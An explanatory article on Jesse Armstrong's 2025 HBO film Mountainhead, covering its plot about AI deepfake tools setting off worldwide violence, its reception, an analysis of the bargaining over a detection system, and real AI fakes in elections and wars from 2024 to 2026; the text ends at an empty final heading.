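# Jesse Armstrong's Mountainhead and its AI deepfake crisis

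## The film and the crisis it shows

*Mountainhead* is a satirical television film that the British screenwriter Jesse Armstrong wrote and directed for the American network HBO. It runs for 109 minutes and premiered on 31 May 2025. Four technology executives spend a weekend in a mountain mansion in Utah while AI-made videos spread on a social media platform that one of them owns, setting off killings, riots and financial panic around the world. Armstrong is best known for the HBO drama *Succession*, which is about a media mogul and his four children and ended in 2023. Before that, he co-created the British comedies *Peep Show* and *Fresh Meat* and wrote for the political satire *The Thick of It*. *Mountainhead* was the first feature film he directed.

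A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show something that did not happen. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from a request. Misinformation is false content that people spread, whether or not they intend to deceive, and disinformation is the kind they spread in order to deceive. Content moderation means a platform's decisions to remove, label, limit or leave up what its users post. In the film, Venis Parish controls both the generative AI tools that make the fakes and the moderation that could limit them.

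### The four men

The men call themselves the Brewsters and have agreed not to do business during the weekend. Berman (2025), in *With Mountainhead, the Creator of Succession Targets a Group That's Beyond Satire*, notes that they quickly break this agreement because each man has come for something.

| Character | Actor | Business | What he wants from the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venis Parish | Cory Michael Smith | Traam, a social media platform with about four billion users | To buy Jeff's company |
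| Jeff Abredazi | Ramy Youssef | Bilter, an AI company whose system tells real content from fake | To keep his company |
| Randall Garrett | Steve Carell | Investments, including an early stake in Traam | To survive an incurable cancer by uploading his mind to a computer |
| Hugo "Souper" Van Yalk | Jason Schwartzman | Slowzo, a meditation app | Money for the app |

Hugo owns the house, Mountainhead, whose name puns on *The Fountainhead*, a novel by Ayn Rand that many free-market libertarians admire. His nickname is short for "soup kitchen", because he has only $521 million and the others are billionaires. The men take their ranking by wealth seriously enough to hike up a mountain and write their net worths on their chests in lipstick.

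*The Real Life Tech Execs That Inspired Jesse Armstrong’s Mountainhead*, an interview by Chow, lists the four archetypes Armstrong began with: the dynamo (Venis), the usurper (Jeff), the father (Randall) and the hanger-on (Hugo). He then built each man out of several real people. He called the characters "Frankenstein monsters with limbs sewn together" and declined to confirm particular matches, though he acknowledged bits of the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks in them.

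The detailed matching is therefore Chow's own, and viewers can disagree with it because no character is based on just one man. Venis resembles Elon Musk in his wealth, his wish to leave Earth and his plans for "anti-woke" AI. He also resembles Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in running a vast platform that critics accuse of putting growth ahead of preventing harm. Randall shares the early Facebook investor Peter Thiel's obsession with longevity, and Andreessen's conviction that American companies must build AI as fast as they can, partly to keep China from controlling it. Chow compares Jeff to the heads of the AI laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Sceptics accuse all three of compromising their principles to get the resources they need. Hugo reminds Chow, more loosely, of the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and his meditation retreats.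 The Carnegie Council's *Ethics on Film* (2025) also suggests Altman as a possible model for Jeff, and adds Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange who went to prison for fraud. Chow sees Bankman-Fried in Randall instead, because Randall uses philosophy to justify murder.

### Why Armstrong made it quickly

The project grew out of Armstrong's 2023 review of *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried, for *The Times Literary Supplement*. He then read biographies and histories of Silicon Valley and listened to podcasts in which technology executives talk to each other. Goldberg's *From the creator of ‘Succession,’ a delicious satire of the tech right* names Lex Fridman's show and *All-In*. He could not get the executives' voices out of his head. The BBC's *Why Succession creator Jesse Armstrong is writing about rich people again* reports that he joked at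 the Hay Festival that AI companies had scraped writers' work to train their models, so he would "scrape them back".

The dialogue has so much jargon that MacLellan (2025) wrote readers a guide to it, *From ‘chunky numbers’ to ‘Decel’*. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for a person who wants AI development to slow down, and the other characters use it on Jeff.

Armstrong told Goldberg that the idea came to him in November 2024. He said at Hay and in an interview with Pickard (2025), in *Peak TV*, that he pitched it to HBO's chief executive, Casey Bloys, in December. The Motion Picture Association's *Peak Performance* dates the pitch to January, but two interviews from the week of the premiere give December. He began the script in January 2025, writing some of it in the back of vans while he and his crew looked for a house to film in. Pre-production started in February, and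 the crew filmed in Utah in March, over 22 shooting days. In the last week of production, HBO's parent company, Warner Bros. Discovery, announced the premiere date in *HBO Original Film MOUNTAINHEAD, Written And Directed By Jesse Armstrong*. Armstrong finished editing in May.

Armstrong gave several reasons for making the film quickly. He said at Hay that anxieties about AI "move quite fast" and that he wanted to write in the same mood in which people would watch. He told Pickard that a year or 18 months ago now feels like a long time ago, and that he wanted the film to come out in the same short period in which he wrote it. He had also never directed a feature, and working fast on a modest budget made him less nervous.

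Armstrong was writing about technology oligarchs in the weeks when real ones attended Donald Trump's second inauguration and Musk took charge of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. He described such coincidences as "spooky" in ThePrint's *I’m interested in writing about power*. By July 2025 the Carnegie Council's reviewer thought the film already felt dated. The script is a guess, from the first weeks of 2025, about what would happen if a platform gave convincing AI video to everyone at once, so its date matters when comparing it with real events.

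### The crisis from launch to breakfast

Just before the weekend, Venis releases an update to Traam that includes new AI video tools. According to Berman, Venis goes ahead despite his advisers' warning that it will cause violence. He announces the launch with a misspelt one-word obscenity, and his staff assure him that the misspelling is hilarious. The tools let any Traam user make and share deepfakes that nobody can identify as fake.

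According to Goldberg, users around the world make videos of their enemies committing rapes or desecrating sacred sites, and the faces in them belong to ordinary people. Prospect's *No Succession* (2025) describes how others believe the videos and take revenge for atrocities that never took place. That revenge gives the next group a real grievance. Old hatreds and a tool that makes footage to support them are enough to keep the violence going, without a foreign government or central propagandist.

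Jeff gives the fullest account of the damage when he confronts Venis. Michigan Public's *'Succession' creator's new moguls are tech gods gazing down from 'Mountainhead'* reproduces the dialogue, in which he says people are using generative AI to send "hyper-personalized messages" and "unfalsifiable deep-fakes", that these promote attacks close to genocide, and that they are "creating sectarian division with video evidence". He also lists market instability and fraud. His list groups harms that work in different ways. A fake atrocity has to convince a crowd, a fraudulent message has to convince one person with access to money, and a false report that moves a market may have to be believed for only a few minutes.

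The violence starts far from Utah and comes closer. The Carnegie Council's synopsis describes something like civil war over ethnic grievances in India and then Armenia, followed by shootings over minor disagreements in the American Midwest, the assassination of the mayor of Paris, and eventually trouble in nearly every country. *Mountainhead is a tech-bro horror show* (Cooke, 2025) adds "genocide-adjacent" events as far off as Uzbekistan, and debt defaults by Argentina and Italy. People panic-buy, stock markets crash, and governments begin to falter. Meanwhile, Jeff's fortune grows because his company owns the only system that can tell fake footage from real, and he will not sell it.

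The American president telephones Venis, who refuses to withdraw the tools or limit them. The men have already been musing about taking over "a couple of failing nations" and running them like start-ups. After the call, Venis wonders aloud whether they should "coup out the U.S." as well. Coyle's *‘Succession’ Creator Goes After Tech Oligarchs in Delicious Satire, ‘Mountainhead’* quotes one of them calling the idea "a pretty big enchilada". Randall asks whether they are "the Bolsheviks of a new techno world order". He also puts Hugo on a video call with an Argentine power-broker to discuss a coup there, and from then on the Carnegie Council's reviewer treats the plan as more than talk. At some point the taps in the house run dry, and Hugo hurries his guests into his bunker.

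Then the men turn on each other. Jeff secretly proposes to Randall that they take Traam from Venis, Randall betrays him, and the other three clumsily try to kill Jeff before settling for a contract he signs under threat. By breakfast they have lost interest in overthrowing governments. Armstrong told Goldberg that such men would be poor at it because much of society and government "is not amenable to a tech approach".

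Nearly all of this reaches the audience second-hand, because the characters rarely leave the mansion and follow events outside through their phones, their calls and the news. Armstrong confined them there because he wanted a cheap first film and liked the pressure of a locked house, but the confinement also puts viewers in the same position as Traam's users. They see clips of horrors on a small screen and have no independent view of the streets, and the film's premise is that such clips can no longer prove anything. News reports and the president's alarm make it clear that people are dying, but not whether any single clip is genuine.

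Armstrong also never explains how Traam's tools work, or how Bilter's system recognises their output. The Carnegie Council's reviewer supposes that both are a few steps beyond the AI of mid-2025 and notes that nobody mentions the computing power they would need. Viewers learn that the fakes are convincing, spread very fast and can be made by almost anyone. The film leaves out what Traam's software promotes and what its moderators are doing that night, so viewers cannot tell how much of the disaster comes from the video generator and how much from the platform that distributes the videos.

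### Why the men leave the tools on

Venis could end the sharing of AI videos by switching Traam off, but the Carnegie Council's reviewer says he keeps it running because shutting it down would cost him billions. Venis never gives this reason himself. He says people need to adapt to new technology and should look at the cool art that users are making. Elsewhere he says the scenes of violence are not real. These two defences are hard to reconcile, because people would have nothing to adapt to if nothing were happening.

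Chow compares the first defence with Altman's case for releasing ChatGPT and other tools quickly, so that the public can see what the technology can do. The comparison is a little generous to Venis. The defence depends on people having time to adapt, but Venis gave the tools to half of humanity at once, against advice, and he makes the argument after the killing has begun.

Linda Holmes, in Michigan Public's *'Mountainhead' skewers the tech elite* (2025), hears two meanings in Venis's second defence. He means that the videos might be AI, but he also seems to mean that events are not quite real when they happen to other people. Earlier he has asked Randall, "Do you believe in other people?", and wondered whether there can be eight billion of them "as real as us". Randall laughs and answers, "Well, obviously not." The first meaning is more useful to Venis, because once fakes are common, anyone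 can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend, and Venis, who built the tools that make the excuse believable, is the first to benefit from it.

Some of his other lines express a mood more than an argument. "Nothing means anything. And everything's funny and cool," he says, as quoted in Marketing Magazine's *The Sick Side of AI*. He also says, "You can't halt a slave revolt halfway." The Carnegie Council's reviewer takes this to mean that the slaves are the billions of people outside, and that they will kill one another before they reach the mansion.

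Randall uses philosophy to justify the violence. "You're always going to get some people dead," he says early on, and later, as the men discuss how to profit from the crisis, "That's why I'm so excited about these atrocities!" He cites Hegel, Kant and Plato, and applies "creative destruction", the economists' term for new businesses replacing old ones, to massacres. His motive is to escape death. He is dying, has refused to accept the diagnosis, and believes that Venis's companies will let him live on as software if nothing slows them down. Carell, who plays him, says in the interview *Jesse Armstrong Finds Sympathy for ‘Rich Assholes’ in Mountainhead* that Randall "sees a way of cheating" death and makes his decisions to the detriment of the rest of the world.

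### What Armstrong says the film is for

Armstrong says most consistently that he writes about power. He told the Indian news agency PTI, in a report published by ThePrint, that the men's wealth matters to the story, but that its centre is their ability to change how most people in the world receive information and how good that information is. He focused on trust in an interview with A Martínez of the American radio network NPR, which Michigan Public carried on its site. He said technology leaders know more than the public about what they are building, so the public can do little except hope that those leaders have other people's interests in mind.

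He is more guarded about whether the film is a warning. He told Chow that he had not meant to paint technology leaders or AI development as wholly bad, then conceded, "Maybe I do have some anxieties." He said he was channelling fears that AI leaders had voiced themselves. If someone who knows the technology better than anyone thinks there is "a 1/5th chance that it's going to wipe out humanity", and that person counts as an optimist, he finds it "legitimately quite unnerving". Such estimates usually concern AI systems that escape human control, or that put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. Neither happens in *Mountainhead*, where the AI does what users ask and the users do the killing. The extinction risk he cites therefore explains the film's dread better than it supports the plot.

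He also does not treat the people who build AI as villains. In the interview that also features Carell, he says many of them enter the field with a genuine sense of responsibility. But he says the "unbelievable amount of money" involved and lagging regulation make keeping a clear head "almost an inhuman task".

In June 2026, a year after the premiere, Armstrong said in Broadcast's *Succession, The Thick of It and Mountainhead creator on AI, disliking Trump* that nobody close to the industry would watch the film and conclude that he knew technology thoroughly. The research had to be solid, he said, but any insight would be "about the people and the ways of thinking". He would be pleased if the film changed a viewer's attitudes, but he does not expect it to. In the same interview he ruled out using AI in his own writing, even to draw up a reading list he would rely on, and compared its effect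 on creative work to road salt landing on ice. His remark about insight is a fair guide to the film, which makes a much stronger claim about how a certain kind of executive would reason during such a crisis than about whether the crisis would unfold as shown.

### What the critics made of it

Reviews were generally favourable but not very enthusiastic. The review aggregator Rotten Tomatoes counts 73% of 97 reviews as positive, and Metacritic, another aggregator, gives an average score of 66 out of 100. The film drew 1.3 million viewers in its first days, the most for an HBO original film since 2020, and earned an Emmy nomination for outstanding television movie.

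Some critics thought *Mountainhead* was barely fictional. The Carnegie Council's reviewer said it sometimes felt like a documentary about the early months of Trump's second term, and The Quint's *Mountainhead Review* argued that Armstrong hardly had to invent any absurdities. Coyle called it "frightfully credible". Suderman (2025), in *Mountainhead Is a Shallow Satire of Tech Billionaires*, disagreed and found the script zippy but short on insight. Berman thought the film's closeness to life was the problem, because real technology moguls say outrageous things in public all the time and leave a satirist nothing to unmask. She also found the four men a little flat, as if Armstrong had assembled them from news articles and bad posts. Prospect's reviewer thought the film slid into caricature, which its targets could easily dismiss, and blamed the schedule and the running time of under two hours,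 noting that *Succession* had whole seasons to make contemptible people interesting.

Critics also disagreed about the murder plot. The NZ Herald's critic thought it turned a black comedy about real fears into "increasingly untenable farce", and Cooke also preferred the first half. Holmes enjoyed the slapstick and thought it showed that these supposed masters of the universe cannot do anything difficult with their own hands. Kenny observed in *Mountainhead* that the men cannot admit they are powerless over a crisis they helped to start, so they think about how to make money from it.

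Most of the praise for the film's realism concerns the men. Fewer critics asked whether the catastrophe was believable. Cooke joked that it could arrive within hours but gave no reasons. Goldberg argued that the premise was not "far-fetched". She judged that tools like Traam's were probably months rather than years away, and pointed to Myanmar, where Facebook posts accusing Muslims of rape had helped to fuel a genocide. Those posts are strong evidence that false accusations on a social network can contribute to mass killing. But they date from before anyone could generate a convincing video on request, so they do not show how much worse such videos would make the violence.

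## The bargaining over the detection system

The Ringer's *The Cringe, Chaotic, and Current World of HBO's 'Mountainhead'* quotes Jeff calling Bilter's system a "filter for nightmares", and the Carnegie Council's synopsis quotes another description, "the cure to digital cancer". Most reviewers describe the system as a detector, a program that estimates from a file alone whether AI made or altered it. Berman describes something closer to content moderation, an AI that could automatically filter out the most inflammatory posts on Traam. A detector would pass a genuine video of a lynching and flag a harmless AI-made joke, while a filter for inflammatory posts might do the reverse. For the plot to work, Bilter's system has to do both jobs.

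Venis wants to own the detection system because he could then leave his new video tools on and claim to have the fakes under control, without accepting blame for the launch. Jeff wants to keep his company, but he needs Venis's computing power to thrive, as Chow points out. Randall was Venis's first investor, and Venis has promised to upload him first, according to Mullally (2025) in *Mountainhead spoiler review*. Hugo has no particular interest in detecting fakes; he has $521 million and wants another $479 million to reach a billion.

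### From the first approach to the sauna

The men's ban on business has a slogan, "No deals, no meals, no high heels", which Randall repeats to his friends soon after they meet, as Lucero (2025) quotes in *A SILLY DISPLAY OF WEALTH*. Venis has come to break the ban. Frame Rated's *MOUNTAINHEAD (2025)* interprets him as treating the violence as his way to get Jeff's technology, which he promises to use to curb the deepfakes. His pitch is odd because his case for a sale becomes more urgent as the killing gets worse, even though he could reduce the killing without a sale.

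Jeff needles Venis for having launched "4Chan on fucking acid". 4Chan is an anonymous message board notorious for abuse. In *Mountainhead is a whip-smart dystopian comedy*, d'Ancona says Jeff knows that Venis covets Bilter despite his bravado. Randall and Hugo join in and press Jeff to sell, but he refuses.

The men then go up the mountain to write their fortunes on their chests. *Why Mountainhead's 'tech bro' satire rings eerily true* lists the fortunes and matching headgear: golden laurels for Venis at $220 billion, a captain's hat for Randall at $63 billion and a sailor's hat for Jeff at $59 billion, while Hugo gets a ladle. They shout "Mountain god accelerator legacy manifestation!" into the valley (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The crisis has worsened by the time they are back indoors, and Bilter's share price soon jumps again. Jeff is now richer than Randall, and the two quarrel about swapping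 hats.

The American president then calls, and Venis refuses to roll back or limit the tools. Randall is not on the call. The Carnegie Council's reviewer links Randall's turn towards coups and power cuts to two slights, his lost rank and the missed conversation. This reading is plausible, since he has spent years as the group's "Papa Bear".

Venis's refusal leaves Jeff with a choice between selling to him and removing him. Jeff takes Randall aside and proposes that they push Venis out of Traam, accept the safeguards the US government wants, and give the government Bilter's technology for use in regulation. Nobody else in the film suggests putting both the platform and the detector under outside control. But Randall, who fears a slowdown more than anyone else in the group, decides that Jeff is "a decelerationist and a snake" and tells the other two.

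Randall's oncologist has told him that the right treatment could give him another five to 15 years, according to Berman, and the men think they could upload minds in about five if they are in charge. Randall might therefore survive a delay of several years, so his panic is not clearly justified. But he has already called the oncologist stupid and left him on an airport tarmac, and he disregards the prognosis.

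The three men then reason their way to murder. One argues that if the greatest happiness requires Jeff's absence, the question is "why wouldn’t we?" Another would need to prove that the death would save "a net multiplicity of future lives". Armstrong told Hypebeast's *Welcome to ‘Mountainhead’* (2025) that this scene was perhaps the pivotal one and a technical challenge, because the audience had to believe from the start that a person could persuade his colleagues to commit such an act. The men count the future lives that Jeff's death might save, but none of them counts the people dying that evening, whom Venis could help by turning off his tools.

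According to the entertainment site Sportskeeda, the other men try to kill Jeff by throwing him off a stairwell, then by smothering him with a pillow, and finally by trapping him in the sauna with petrol and a lighter. Jeff saves himself by writing out terms under which Venis will buy Jeff's AI system for $45 billion and Jeff will buy Hugo's meditation app, Slowzo, for $2 billion. Only Sportskeeda gives these sums, so they are less certain than the figures on the men's chests. Mullally says the same document signs over Jeff's whole company.

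After breakfast, as Jeff gets into his car, he tells Venis that he plans to get out of everything he agreed to in the contract. Venis threatens to sue, then asks him to do the deal properly. Jeff agrees, if they cut Randall out. He warns that he thinks Traam will fail even with Bilter's help, and that once inside the company he will try to force Venis out. Venis says that is what makes it exciting. Randall sees the end of their conversation from a distance and drives away. Hugo, now a billionaire, sits on his deck with his meditation app and laughs.

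### Why waiting pays

The film gives the figures, but no character does the calculations, and the analysis that follows is this reference's own. The closest published analysis is the Carnegie Council's discussion, which compares the billions Venis would lose by switching Traam off with the control Jeff would lose by selling.

Jeff starts with $59 billion, $4 billion less than Randall, so he needs a gain of about 7% to pass him if Randall's fortune stays level. He makes that gain in a few hours, without selling anything or improving his product, because people in the outside world have become more frightened.

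Suppose Jeff has reached $63 billion and expects another stretch of violence to add a further $4 billion. If Venis withdraws the tools, the panic ends and Jeff falls back to $59 billion. Selling now guarantees him $63 billion, while waiting leaves him with either $67 billion or $59 billion, so waiting is the better bet if he thinks withdrawal is less likely than not. The further $4 billion gain is an assumption, but the direction of the result does not depend on it. Jeff has just watched Venis turn down the president of the United States, so he can put the chance of withdrawal well below half.

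Withdrawing a flagship product on the weekend of its launch could easily cut Venis's fortune by 2%, or $4.4 billion, which is more than Jeff needs to overtake Randall. Venis would also be conceding that his advisers were right. Buying Bilter would cost more on paper, since $45 billion is about a fifth of his fortune, but he would own something valuable and could keep the tools running. He could afford to withdraw them, though, because even if he lost half his money he would still have $110 billion, far more than Randall or Jeff had on the mountain.

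The two refusals also support each other. Venis can hold out because he may still get a technical fix, and Jeff can hold out because the price of that fix keeps rising as long as Venis will not withdraw. Each can tell himself, with some truth, that the other is prolonging the crisis.

Neither Venis's nor Jeff's calculation includes the deaths. Economists call harm to people outside a deal an externality, such as smoke from a factory. Venis pays nothing for a massacre in India, so it does not offset the billions he keeps by leaving the tools on. Jeff's position is worse in one respect, because the massacre makes his company more valuable. The Carnegie Council's reviewer notes that he admits to making his billions from the suffering.

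Delay also makes Jeff's product, Bilter, less able to prevent bloodshed, even as its market price climbs through the night. Bilter could have flagged the first faked atrocities before crowds acted on them. Once the crowds have taken revenge, there is footage of real bodies, which an accurate detector would mark as genuine.

Hugo is $479 million short of being a billionaire, which is about 0.2% of Venis's fortune. Venis, his richest guest, could have given him that much at any point in their friendship and hardly noticed. Nobody offers to make Hugo a billionaire until there is petrol on the sauna floor, when Jeff puts a price on Slowzo that is nearly four times everything Hugo had.

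### Options nobody takes

The obvious alternative to a sale was a licence, which would have let Jeff keep his company while Traam paid to run the detector. With four billion users, a fee of one dollar per user per year would bring in about $4 billion annually, roughly the sum that put him ahead of Randall. Venis would have had his filter without spending $45 billion, but he would have depended on a rival who could raise the fee or cut him off. Jeff would have had to help a man he wanted to remove. The two men could probably have agreed on a price, but neither would let the other keep control.

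Jeff could have lent the detector free for a fixed number of days during the emergency and argued about money afterwards. This would have cost him little beyond the premium that the panic was adding to his shares. He could also have bypassed Venis, run the most dangerous clips through Bilter himself and given the results to broadcasters and police. The results would have reached fewer people than a filter inside Traam, but a warning to the police in one Indian city might have stopped a massacre.

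Venis had the easiest option. He could have suspended Traam's new video tools until he had a working filter, while keeping the rest of the platform open. Jeff might then have quickly lost his leverage, because demand for his detection system would have fallen once the deepfakes stopped spreading.

### The case against Jeff

Jeff is the closest the film has to a conscience, but Armstrong told NPR that on one level "he’s the worst", because he could help stop the worst things happening in the world if he cooperated. Berman makes the same criticism more bluntly, writing that Jeff keeps berating Venis over the body count when he could put his ego aside, "flip a switch, and end it".

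Ramy Youssef, who plays Jeff, told Hypebeast that the character strays into "the neighborhood of integrity" but is ultimately concerned with his own well-being and net worth. In an Entertainment Weekly interview, *Ramy Youssef, Jason Schwartzman, and Steve Carell weigh in on “Mountainhead”'s ambiguous ending* (2025), he said that men of this type often lack empathy. Jeff doesn't, and Youssef said he "might be the most dangerous of them" because he understands what is happening and still acts as if he did not.

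Berman's switch is too simple, because Bilter can filter Traam only if Venis installs it, and no filter would stop a riot that had already started. Armstrong also gives Jeff a serious defence in the same NPR interview. He said it is an open question whether Jeff trusts Venis, and that Jeff will not "roll the dice" on his friend acting for humanity's benefit. Venis's conduct over the launch and the president's call justifies that suspicion. If he owned the only reliable detector, he could leave it off, apply it only in some countries, or have it mark genuine evidence against him as fake, and nobody else would be able to check.

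Jeff's distrust is a good reason not to sell Bilter to Venis. It is a much weaker reason not to license it with conditions or publish its results, and it doesn't explain why he tries neither. His plan to bring in the government counts in his favour, but he came to it late and made it part of a scheme to take over his rival's company.

Jeff's behaviour the next morning weakens the defence most. By then Venis has refused the president and tried to burn Jeff alive. Jeff has more reason than ever to distrust him, yet he agrees to a partnership. His one condition concerns Randall. He does not ask Venis to suspend the tools, admit inspectors or switch the filter on by a certain date. He tells Venis he will take control from within, and a sympathetic viewer could accept that as his reason, but people would go on dying while he tried, and the day before he had been willing to involve the government.

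### What the ending implies

Armstrong spent a week with other writers testing what might happen to Jeff in the sauna, then kept his original ending. He wanted, as Soap Central quotes him, the "tone of an accommodation being made". The accommodation is between two owners. The sauna terms that Sportskeeda lists are prices, and they don't require Venis to use what he is buying. Mullally expects the partners to build Jeff's technology into Traam to make the platform more powerful. But a company can buy a safety system, never use it, and still cite the purchase as proof that it has acted.

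The film suggests that the public cannot rely on a private sale for its safety. The seller earns the most when people are in the most danger, and the buyer may mainly want an excuse to carry on. The people in danger are not party to the contract and cannot enforce it, and even a government that knows what it wants can only telephone and ask for it.

Much of this follows from Armstrong's plot, which has one detector, one platform that matters and no law that compels either owner to act. A second company with a comparable detector would have undercut Jeff within hours, and he would have lost the sale by waiting. If a court could have made Venis pay damages for the deaths, withdrawal would have looked cheap by comparison.

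## AI fakes in real conflicts and elections, 2024 to 2026

Jeff's detector is worth a fortune because the fakes on Traam set off massacres. For real fakes to do the same, five things would have to be true:

- Almost anyone can make a convincing fake cheaply.
- The fakes reach large numbers of people.
- Many of those people believe them.
- Some of the believers turn violent.
- Corrections arrive too late or do not work.

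The film needs all five at once. Real cases usually support one or two of them and leave the others open.

### The 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb", according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Donald Trump shared images, some made with AI, suggesting that the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. But the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

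In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation.

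The researchers estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. The Biden call was a fixed recording, so a voice impersonator could have made it. Simpler tricks, known as cheap fakes, were also far more common. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words, and another person cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. The News Literacy Project, which tracked falsehoods about the American election, found seven cheap fakes for every AI-made one. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one.

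The database behind these counts would not include a fake that nobody recognised, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it may be missing many entries. Their cost comparison applies better to election campaigns than to the film. A campaign can easily spend $300 on a video editor, but Traam's fakes come from ordinary users in the middle of a riot, and few of them would pay that much or wait a day for the result.

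The 2024 elections showed that people could make fakes cheaply and get them in front of voters, but provided very little evidence that the fakes changed what voters did.

### Conflicts and protests in 2025

Armed conflict is closer to the film's subject. The Quint's *Fact-Checker's Take on 'Mountainhead'* describes eight AI-generated visuals that the Indian news site debunked during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. One image showed a burning fighter jet, supposedly an Indian Rafale, and still carried the watermark of Meta's AI tool. Another was said to show a destroyed stadium in Rawalpindi.

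The deepfakes targeted both Pakistani and Indian leaders. In one, Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, appeared to say that his country had to retreat. In the original speech, he had told parliament that Pakistan had shot down five Indian jets. Other videos showed Narendra Modi and two of his ministers apologising for losing. Another fake used a cloned voice over a real briefing by Colonel Sofia Qureshi, who presented the Indian army's updates, so that she appeared to say she was a Muslim but not a terrorist. This fake most closely resembles those in the film because it drew attention to a religious division inside India.

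The Quint reports that several of these items went viral, but it gives no audience figures and links none of them to an attack. It also notes that established Indian news organisations broadcast complete falsehoods during the same conflict without using AI.

Within weeks, Google released Veo 3, a better video generator that also produces sound. *TIME*'s Andrew Chow and Billy Perrigo tested it, and The Quint cites one of the results, a realistic video of a Pakistani crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple. This is almost exactly what Traam's users make in the film, and it came from a commercial product released at about the time of the premiere. The test is good evidence that such footage had become easy to produce, but because the journalists made the clip as a demonstration, it doesn't show whether people would believe it.

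When Israel and Iran fought a short war in June 2025, fact-checkers expected the usual recycled footage but at first found none, according to the European Digital Media Observatory's *The First AI War*. Residents of Tehran were posting so much genuine material that there was little demand for anything else. Some people dismissed the genuine material, claiming that a photograph of a corpse in rubble in Tehran came from Syria. AI-made scenes of a ruined Tel Aviv appeared within a day of Iran's retaliation.

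By August, fake footage of mass protests was circulating on Instagram and Facebook, in a year with many real protests. People were sharing the clips as real despite visible signs that they were fake. Tariq (2025), in *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests*, pointed out blank placards, garbled text and, in one clip, the logo of Google's video generator.

### The Iran war of 2026

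On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Four days later, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, said the war might already have set a record for viral AI fakes in a conflict, according to *AI on the frontlines* from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

The audience figures for AI fakes about the Iran war are much larger than anything from 2024. Thompson (2026), in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, counted more than 110 different AI-made images and videos in two weeks, including explosions that never happened and protests by soldiers who do not exist. Copeland's BBC report, *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech*, reported that misleading AI content about the war had collected hundreds of millions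 of views. One video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper in flames had tens of millions. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher in Queensland, told the BBC that work which once needed professional production "can now be done in minutes".

The people behind the fakes had different motives. *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war* (Ward, 2026) describes both state propaganda and individuals who wanted views because they earned money from them. The film has no counterpart to the second group, because hatred alone motivates the people who make its videos. The official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also posted a video in which he urged Iranians in Farsi to overthrow their rulers. Netanyahu does not speak Farsi, and Spanish fact-checkers found that AI had generated the audio.

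False clips could spread without high-quality AI imagery. A Belgian journalist whose work the EBU cites thought that a clip supposedly showing a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa came from an older AI model, because the smoke and debris looked like a cartoon. A widely shared clip said to show a drone attack on the American embassy in Riyadh was made without AI and showed the aftermath of a car accident.

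The war strongly supports the film's claims about the cost and reach of fakes. View counts are much weaker evidence of belief, since a viewer may have scrolled past, laughed or watched the same clip twice. The published totals cover only items and views, so they don't show how many people attacked someone because of a fake.

Corrections did not reliably stop fakes from circulating either. On 15 November 2026 Trump posted a video of American soldiers kneeling in prayer on a runway. *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video* (Willis, 2026) notes that the fact-checking site Lead Stories had identified the video as AI-made in April, about seven months earlier. The video accused nobody of anything, so it is weak evidence about fakes that provoke violence.

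### The graves at Minab

The war also produced a clear case of the liar's dividend, in which people dismissed genuine evidence as fake.

On the first day of the 2026 war, strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, including at least 110 schoolchildren, and preliminary investigations found that the United States was probably responsible. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photo of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the photo AI-generated. Journalists then verified it as authentic.

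Verification took much longer than the one-sentence denial. Broadcasters in the EBU's network located the school by comparing satellite images with the signs on two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings, then checked the location against eyewitness videos. Meanwhile, X's chatbot, Grok, told users for hours that a genuine picture of the destruction was an old one.

Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-made image of a child's bloodstained backpack and linked it to the school. Mahsa Alimardani told the fact-checker PolitiFact that the regime had "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery" and so helped people who denied the bombing. The people who doubted the graves may have been sincere, because the Iranian state has lied about its own violence for decades, but the bereaved families still had to prove that their children were dead.

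Alimardani and Rigot also describe a more immediate danger from the war of June 2025. Many Iranians did not trust Israel's warnings to evacuate parts of Tehran, which were often vague or arrived at night during an internet blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and forged official messages were circulating alongside the real ones, so residents had to guess whether bombs were coming. In a news report in the film, community leaders advise people "not to trust online news reports, no matter how convincing they appear". A family in Tehran who followed that advice could have ignored a real warning and been killed. Alimardani and Rigot blame the distrust mainly on governments' records of deception and say AI added to it. They do not estimate how many people died because they ignored a genuine warning.

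### Experiments on belief and warnings

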